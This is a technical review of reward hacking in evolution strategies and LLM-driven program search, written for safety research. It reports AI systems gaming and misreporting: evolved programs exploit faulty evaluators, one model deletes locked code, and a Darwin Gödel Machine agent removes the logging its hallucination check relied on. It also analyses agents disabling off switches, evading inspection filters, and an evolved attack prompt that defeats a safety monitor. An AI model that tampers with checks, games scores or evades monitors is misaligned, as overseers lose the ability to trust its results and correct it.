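The largest networks trained with an evolution strategy are language models, and the best-known result about their safety seems to contradict the theory that black-box search favors evasion. Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for short answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes exploited the reward by producing nonsense, but those trained with an evolution strategy did not. They conclude that evolution strategies are inherently less susceptible to reward hacking. Nobody interrupted the models, so the result does not show whether they would learn to evade interruption.

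Six of the nine researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, according to the poster Qiu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The lab belongs to a technology company that promotes the method on its website.

In Qiu and colleagues' method, each of the 30 noisy copies always picks its most probable next word or symbol, so the copies differ only in their parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 43.8% for the best reinforcement learning method. The evolution strategy also scored highest on the other six models they tried.

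### A reward for short answers

In the conciseness experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the reward

$$R=-\,\lvert \mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)\rvert$$

where y is the model's response, s is a short reference answer and len counts characters. They used only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the reference. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with "No" as the reference.

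This reward doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Any single character earns a perfect score on the first prompt, and any two characters do on the second. The answer "Yes", which follows from the premises about penguins, scores lower than two random symbols.

Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, the policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. GRPO also produced 30 responses per prompt. Some GRPO runs included a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model, based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. The evolution strategy had no such penalty. They ran each setting for 1,000 rounds with each of four random seeds, then tested the models on eight other short questions. They rescaled the reward so that 1 is perfect and 0 means a response 2,000 characters too long.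 The table gives the average reward converted back into characters.

| Method | Average reward | Average length error | KL divergence | Hacking seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 266 characters | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 258 characters | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 178 characters | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 238 characters | 1.384 | No |
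| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 222 characters | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 162 characters | 0.813 | No |

Qiu and colleagues describe the hacked responses as short strings of nonsensical symbols. They don't give a numerical criterion for hacking or report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward. They left the hacked runs out of the averages, so the first two rows show only GRPO runs that didn't hack the reward.

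The evolution strategy ran 12 times, with four seeds at each of three noise levels. If each run had a 20% chance of hacking, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing none in 12 runs. *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the first version of the paper, mentions "a couple of examples" of hacking by the evolution strategy too, but the latest version of the paper reports none.

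A more basic limitation is that nonsense never earned more reward than a correct answer of the right length, so the evolution strategy lost no reward by avoiding it. The experiment shows which of several equally rewarded solutions each method tends to find, but an agent that can disable its off switch earns more reward by doing so.

Models trained with GRPO also stopped hacking once the KL penalty was large enough. Qiu and colleagues reply that the right penalty probably varies from problem to problem and takes an extensive search to find. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) partly supports them. In one experiment, training without a penalty made hacking less common than in the original model, while a penalty of 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A KL penalty keeps a model close to its original behavior, which helps only if that behavior is better than what training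 would otherwise produce.

### Averaging over nearby parameters

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what an evolution strategy optimizes. If F(θ) is the score of a model with parameters θ, the evolution strategy climbs the average score of the noisy copies around θ:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

This *smoothed objective* is high only where most nearby models also score well, so an exploit that works for one exact setting of the parameters but fails for nearby settings adds little to the average.

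In a simple example, a policy has one parameter, and each copy of it is perturbed by noise with a standard deviation of 1. Honest behavior earns 6 over a wide range of parameter values. An exploit elsewhere earns 10, but only within a distance w of one point, and copies that miss this region earn 0. If the policy is centered on that point, its average score is 10 times the share of copies that stay within the region.

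| Distance w | Copies that still exploit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 3.8 |
| 0.84 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 68% | 6.8 |
| 2 | 95% | 9.5 |

The exploit beats honest behavior only when the width w is above 0.84. A search that scored only the central policy would favor the exploit at any width.

Smoothing protects against an exploit only if copies that fail at it earn less than they would by behaving honestly. Suppose the copies that fail fall back on honest behavior and earn 6 instead of 0. If a share p of the copies succeeds and earns 10, the average is 6 + 4p, which is more than honest behavior earns, however narrow the exploit is.

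An earlier experiment by Joel Lehman, Jay Chen, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, which Qiu and colleagues cite, supports part of this explanation. It compared an evolution strategy with a method that estimates the gradient at a single point, using networks of about 167,000 parameters. When the researchers added noise to the networks' parameters, those trained with the evolution strategy lost less performance. The experiment shows that smoothing favors robust solutions, but it doesn't show that such solutions are honest.

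Qiu and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on how the two methods explore. GRPO chooses each word or symbol at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that raises the reward. Their evolution strategy tries such a symbol only if a noisy copy of the model ranks it first. The conciseness experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. If smoothing were responsible, hacking should become more common with less noise. The lowest noise level (σ = 0.0005) produced no hacking, but its average reward fell below the 0.85 they required for the comparison, so those models may not have optimized the reward enough to exploit it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the smoothing hypothesis.

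### Whether exploits are fragile

In the comments on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, one reader objects that an evolution strategy estimates the same gradient as reinforcement learning, so it should hack rewards just as much. This is true when the noise is very small, because the smoothed objective then approaches the ordinary one. A commenter concedes that larger noise would favor wider regions of parameter space but doubts that reward hacks are more brittle than other behavior. Whether a behavior counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted, which has no obvious bearing on how well the behavior survives parameter changes. The commenter suggests adding increasing noise to the parameters of a hacked model and an honest one, and comparing how quickly their rewards fall. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for models trained with an evolution strategy.

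*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that hacks can be fragile. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems with a second language model as the judge. When the model began to fool the judge, the gradient grew sharply, which suggests that the model had entered a steep region of the reward. Penalizing large gradients prevented the hacking. The researchers also prove a link between flat regions and accurate rewards, although the proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out flat regions where the reward is inaccurate.

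Their method uses gradients throughout, so evolution strategies aren't the only methods that tend toward flat regions. If flatness is what prevents hacking, a designer can add this tendency to reinforcement learning.

Some exploits appear before any training, so they don't require a fragile combination of parameters. Çağatan and Zhao found that untrained models often scored well on the visible reward in the safety grids but poorly on the hidden measure, and argue that reward hacking isn't an artifact of particular training choices. In Gallego's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise pressed the off-switch button without any training on the grid. If an evolution strategy started from such a model, many of the model's noisy copies would probably press the button in the first round.

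How far a rarer exploit moves the model depends on how the program weights the scores. Another commenter imagines 1,000 copies, where one finds an exploit that scores 100 and the rest score 1, and suggests that the model would move toward the exploit. Qiu and colleagues' program limits this movement by subtracting the average score in each round and dividing by the standard deviation. With 30 copies, a single outlier can get a weight of at most √29, or about 5.4, whether it scores 100 or a million. Since their learning rate is half the noise scale, the outlier moves the model about 9% of the way toward the copy that found the exploit. An exploit found by one copy in 1,000 would turn up about once every 33 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds these moves could add up, but only if the copies that find the exploit have changed in similar directions.

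*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that noisy copies differ in which problems they solve, so sampling from several copies is more likely to produce a correct answer. By the same argument, a population may also find exploits that a single model would miss.

### What smoothing means for an off switch

Smoothing could protect an off switch if disabling it were a delicate operation. In the warehouse grid, suppose that a share p of an agent's noisy copies completes the route over the button and scores 38, and that the rest get lost and score −100. Suppose also that the direct route is easy enough that every copy of a direct agent follows it. Disabling the switch then gives the higher average when

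$$138p-100 > 42-142q$$

where q is the interruption rate. At the grid's rate of 50%, the right side is −29, so disabling wins if more than 51% of the copies complete the route. If interruptions affected only 5% of direct runs, it would win only if about 98% did. Rare interruptions give the agent little to gain from the button, so a small risk of getting lost cancels the gain.

A language model that has learned to press a button on a 12-step route, though, would probably still do so under most small changes to its parameters. If the copies that miss the button take the direct route instead of getting lost, they score the same as a direct agent. Disabling the switch then gives the higher average score for any p above zero, as long as the interruption rate is above 2.8%.

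Behaving well only during an inspection may be more fragile, because the policy has to distinguish inspection from normal operation. In Langlois and Everitt's Simulation-Oversight task, the deceptive policy scores 2.7 if it never misbehaves in simulation, while the honest policy scores 1.8. If noise made the deceptive policy misbehave in simulation more than about 17% of the time, the honest policy would score higher on average, assuming the noise affected nothing else. Such mistakes may be more common in a large network than in the tables used in that experiment.

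Smoothing also favors more reliable evasion. When some copies of the model evade the inspection and others fail, the update moves toward parameters where fewer copies fail. Qiu and colleagues expect models trained with an evolution strategy to be more robust to attacks and less likely to be compromised by later fine-tuning. If such a model had learned to evade interruption, the same robustness might make the evasion harder to remove with further training.

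This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Langlois and Everitt's theorem. The theorem describes the policy with the highest return under interruption, while Qiu and colleagues observed what a search found in 1,000 rounds, starting from a model that already answered questions in words. An evolution strategy with a fixed noise level also optimizes the smoothed objective, which favors the same behavior as the theorem's objective when the best policy still works under noise, but can favor different behavior when that policy is fragile. Noise in the search is not enough to prevent evasion, since Langlois and Everitt's own evolution strategy learned to disable the off switch.

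### Replications and side effects

No published study appears to interrupt a language model while an evolution strategy trains it. Researchers have instead worked on making the method more efficient and compared its accuracy and side effects with GRPO's.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each large table of parameters from two much smaller tables of random numbers. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tested an improved version in 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also shows how EGGROLL's average update relates to the gradient of the smoothed objective, so the argument about fragile exploits should broadly apply to EGGROLL too.

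The population of 30 may not be essential either. Some researchers succeed with a population of one, while others need about 30. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han) attributes this difference largely to the reward and its normalization. When the reward records only right or wrong, the copies being compared often get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A reward that depended only on whether someone had interrupted the model would have the same problem.

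Two comparisons are less favorable to evolution strategies. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' code on two smaller models and four tasks. GRPO did better than evolution strategies in seven of the eight model-task combinations, usually by a few percentage points. They suggest that differences in the GRPO implementation, the settings or the evaluation may explain why Qiu and colleagues found the opposite on Countdown.

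Abdi and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on Countdown kept its older abilities. With the evolution strategy, the model nearly stopped improving on Countdown after about 200 rounds, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. The GRPO model's HellaSwag score stayed stable.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in sequence, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy on those tasks but affected other abilities differently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Instruction following improved by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 points with GRPO.

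The evolution strategy changed the parameters about 100 times as much as GRPO did, and Hoy and colleagues show that most of this change was a random walk. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the reward, so nothing in the scores corrects the noise that each update adds there. If the reward were completely flat, the expected squared distance from the starting point after T rounds would be

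$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

where d is the number of parameters and N the number of copies. For their settings this gives a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, almost exactly what they measured.

Qiu and colleagues measured their low KL divergence on short questions much like the training prompts, so it may not reflect how far the random walk shifts the model's outputs on other questions. Hoy and colleagues likewise found a lower divergence for the evolution strategy on Countdown after training on Countdown alone. But after further training on mathematics, the model's outputs on chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 under the evolution strategy and by 0.01 under GRPO, though these shifts varied a great deal between random seeds.

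Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with an evolution strategy are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. The results on forgetting give some reason for doubt, because a reward for solving puzzles doesn't test those guardrails and random drift could weaken them. Drift could also weaken a model's willingness to accept interruption, but none of these comparisons measured either effect.

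This kind of drift would not count as learning to evade interruption, since it would happen even if nobody intervened. To tell the two apart, researchers would need control runs without interruptions, with several random seeds.

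## Evolutionary program search driven by language models

Evolutionary program search uses a language model to write programs, which compete for the highest score. Unlike an evolution strategy, it doesn't change the model's parameters. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, and OpenEvolve is an open version of it. Researchers often find that programs in these systems exploit the score. Most of the documented cases involve a faulty evaluator and no intervention. But at least one system bars suspicious programs from becoming parents, the kind of intervention that Ofria's digital organisms evolved to evade.

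### A language model in place of random mutation

As Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe the method, a user first supplies a starting program, a description of the problem and an evaluator that turns each program's output into a score. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, favoring those with high scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the problem description, the parent's code and score, and often a few other good programs.
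3. The language model responds with edits to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, and the system stores the program with its score.

A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mainly suits problems that ask for a mathematical object with good measurable properties. A common test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum is about 2.636.

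GenProg mutates code at random, so an exploit starts as an accident and becomes common only if selection favors it. A language model can read the problem description, the scores and sometimes the evaluator's code, so it may recognize a loophole and write a program that uses it in a single step, before selection has rewarded anything similar. In that case, selection affects only whether the exploit spreads.

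In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) compared two models on the circle problem, using their own system, Vesper, and a separate model that inspected each program for exploits. The inspector flagged 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex. It flagged none of those written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, although at the larger model's rate there would have been about 16 exploits in the two runs. In runs without an inspector, the larger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion, while the smaller model's best scores stayed at about 2.636. Both models had the same evaluator and selection rule, so the difference probably came from the programs they proposed.

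The flagged share rose to 16.6% when the larger model could also read the history of earlier attempts. The model may have picked up exploits from other programs, but with two runs per condition, the increase could also be chance.

### Exploits in four projects

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment had its own evaluator, which AlphaEvolve could not edit. Before a run, a critique agent scanned the setup for known weaknesses and caught many common ones, but programs still often found new exploits during the run. One program defined its own type of list and, in a user's words, "updated the meaning of length". If an evaluator measures such a list, the program determines the result, so protecting the evaluator's code is not enough when the evaluator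 relies on objects that the program supplies.

The mathematicians checked for exploits by looking at score charts and at pictures of what the programs had constructed. They often watched an exploratory run, then restarted with a modified experiment. This human intervention creates little selection for evading it, because stopping a run ends it for every program at once, and no program gains an advantage over its rivals by avoiding the stop. People would have to reuse programs from the runs they trusted before selection could favor exploits that look like real progress.

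The second project had a faulty evaluator and no intervention. When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for choosing which tokens to keep when most of the cache must be discarded. They scored each rule by the model's accuracy on a long-text benchmark with the reduced cache.

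In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, almost matching the full cache's 95.7. This looked suspicious, so Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the programs kept and found that they had kept them all. The language model had deleted the five characters of code that shortened a list of tokens to the most important ones, and the evaluator didn't check how many tokens remained. Once the researchers restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The evaluator now rejects any program that keeps the wrong number of tokens.

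In another run, the model made the same deletion in a function, even though comments in the starting program marked that function as locked. The prompt never told the model that any code was off-limits, and OpenEvolve didn't enforce the comments, so this wasn't disobedience. Deleting five characters could also be a mistake that selection then rewarded, as in GenProg, but redefining the length of a list is much harder to explain as an accident.

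In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind for two tasks. The first was to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The main problem was that a probe's score depends partly on its random starting values, so the search favored designs that scored well by luck. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by training each design several times.

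The exploit appeared in the second task, improving a prompt for generating attacks that get past the safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced attacks so long that they crashed the servers running the model. This case, too, involved only a faulty evaluator, and Kramár and colleagues changed the metric to count a missing response as a failure. They advise starting with short runs and watching measurements that the search doesn't optimize.

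*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the case closest to disabling a monitor. Its system evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code, while their underlying language model stays fixed. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on a check for hallucinations, such as false claims of having used a tool. One agent removed the logging that the check relied on, despite instructions not to. Another scored well without tampering, so an honest solution was possible.

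Such hacks were more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, so hiding those functions may partly remedy the problem. Zhang and colleagues also keep every working agent's code in an archive, so people can trace when a change like this first appeared. The check in this experiment only scored the agents and did not stop or remove them. The tampering therefore exploited an evaluator, but the same edit would also defeat a monitor that could shut an agent down.

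These cases don't show that evolutionary search is more prone to exploits than other methods. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection on digital evolution, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior from across machine learning. They conclude that such behavior is common in learning systems generally. Neither collection can show which methods exploit their evaluators most often.

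### How one inflated score takes over a run

Parent selection can make a single exploit the basis for most later programs. Ishibashi and colleagues used OpenEvolve's standard settings, which divide the programs among five separate populations, called *islands*, of at most five programs each. With probability 0.7, the parent is the one program in the top 20% of an island. Otherwise, it is one of the other four.

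Suppose that one program on a full island has found an exploit, that all its descendants keep it, and that each new program displaces the one with the lowest score. The chance that the next program inherits the exploit is 0.7 at first and rises as exploits fill the other places. The expected number of new programs until all five use the exploit is

$$\frac{1}{0.7}+\frac{1}{0.775}+\frac{1}{0.85}+\frac{1}{0.925}\approx 5$$

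After every 50 programs, the system also copies the best ones to the neighboring islands, which are arranged in a ring. The exploit can reach all five islands in two rounds of copying. The size of the inflated score makes no difference, since 3 and 10 billion both rank above every genuine packing.

In the run where the language model changed locked code, the search had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7 by round 1,073. The exploit scored 95.6 at round 1,264 and ranked first, and the search did not retain the legitimate program. Poudel and colleagues had to go back to the earlier round to report a valid result.

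An exploit doesn't always ruin the search. In Ishibashi and colleagues' runs with the larger model and no inspector, the best valid score was 2.63599, even though exploits scored above 10 billion. The best valid program may have appeared before exploits dominated the search. A language model can also recognize an exploit in the code it is given and replace it with a valid solution, which random mutation would rarely do.

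Other selection rules slow the takeover. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an archived agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score, falls with the number of working children it already has, and never reaches zero. An agent with an inflated score would therefore have many children at first, but other lineages would continue.

### Removing the reward for an exploit

The most direct remedy is to fix the evaluator so that the exploit no longer scores well. Poudel and colleagues did this by checking the number of tokens. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes an environment for evolving programs that train a small language model. When the environment runs a program, it inserts its own data selection and error formula, overriding any changes the program has made to them.

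Another approach is to restrict what the language model can edit. In one experiment in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), programs had to balance work among the parts of a language model known as experts, and one program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model writing the programs could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

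Poudel and colleagues also suggest using models that reason better, because these may be more likely to respect an unenforced rule. They didn't test this, and Ishibashi and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable model may instead find more exploits.

Some exploits are too mild to produce a suspicious score. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used private tests to rescore the best programs from runs on competitive programming problems. Two of the four systems they studied had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score improved while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. Private tests can reveal this overfitting only if the search doesn't use them to select programs.

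A repaired evaluator also creates no pressure to hide the exploit. A program that keeps every token now fails, however innocent its code looks.

### Filters that bar programs from becoming parents

Ishibashi and colleagues' inspector reads a program after the evaluator has scored it, and a flagged program can't become a parent. This is the only case in this section where a supervising system removes individual candidates from the population. The evaluator still gives exploits a high score, so any exploit the inspector misses has a large advantage.

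Any organism that passed Ofria's test kept the same kind of advantage. Vesper's filter is stricter in one respect, because nearly every new program is a new edit and the inspector reads it, whereas Ofria didn't test exact copies of organisms. But once a program passes, it stays in the database and isn't checked again. If the inspector misses even one inflated program, that program could take first place on its island, where it would be the parent of about 70% of the new programs.

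Even a good inspector would probably miss some exploits. If it overlooked one in 20, a run with 26 exploits would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one past it. The programs would then evolve to evade the inspector only if children inherited what fooled it. They often would, because the model edits the parent's code instead of starting again. For example, if convoluted code had hidden the exploit, much of that code would remain in the children.

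Ishibashi and colleagues' results show no sign of this. With the larger model and the filter, the best scores were 2.63599 without the history of earlier attempts and 2.63110 with it. Both are plausible for legitimate packings, so no program with an obviously inflated score got past the filter. It flagged about 236 programs in these four runs, so it can't have missed blatant exploits often. But the runs were short, at about 340 to 570 programs each, and these figures would not reveal an exploit that raised a poor program's score to an ordinary level. Nobody seems to have tested whether exploits become harder to detect over a long run with a filter.

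The filter's benefit is also uncertain. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it improved the larger model's search, but in runs without the history, the filter did not change the best valid score. With the smaller model, which produced no exploits, the filter used part of the budget and the results were slightly worse.

Two other projects show that this kind of search can work against a model that judges its candidates. In one account that Dharna and colleagues collected, an evolutionary search fooled its model-based evaluator, and the researchers switched to a judge that compares candidates with one another. Kramár and colleagues evolved their attack prompt to defeat a monitor. An attack succeeded only if the monitor failed to flag it and the response was harmful. AlphaEvolve raised the success rate from 20% to 26%, although the gain could have come from evading the monitor more often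 or from producing harmful responses more often. In both projects, the judge's verdict was part of the score. A filter applies the same pressure less directly, by determining which high-scoring programs are used to generate new ones.

A language model could also get past a filter without evolution. If the prompt or the files mention an inspector, the model may disguise an exploit on its first attempt. The agent that removed its own logging suggests that models can propose such changes, although the check in that case was the score itself.

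In all of these searches the model's parameters stay fixed, so a trick for evading the filter would survive only in the evolved programs and any record of them. This changes when developers also train the model on the results. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on machine learning tasks in which some models shuffled a sample answer file and submitted it. The developers added a judge that reads each program before it runs and gives flagged programs a reward of −0.5. This makes exploits the judge recognizes less likely, but exploits it misses still earn their full reward, so training could teach the model itself to write them.

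Wang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning while it took part in an evolutionary search. The trained model also made faster progress on problems it had not trained on. If such a model learned to hide exploits from a filter, that skill might carry over to new problems too, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.
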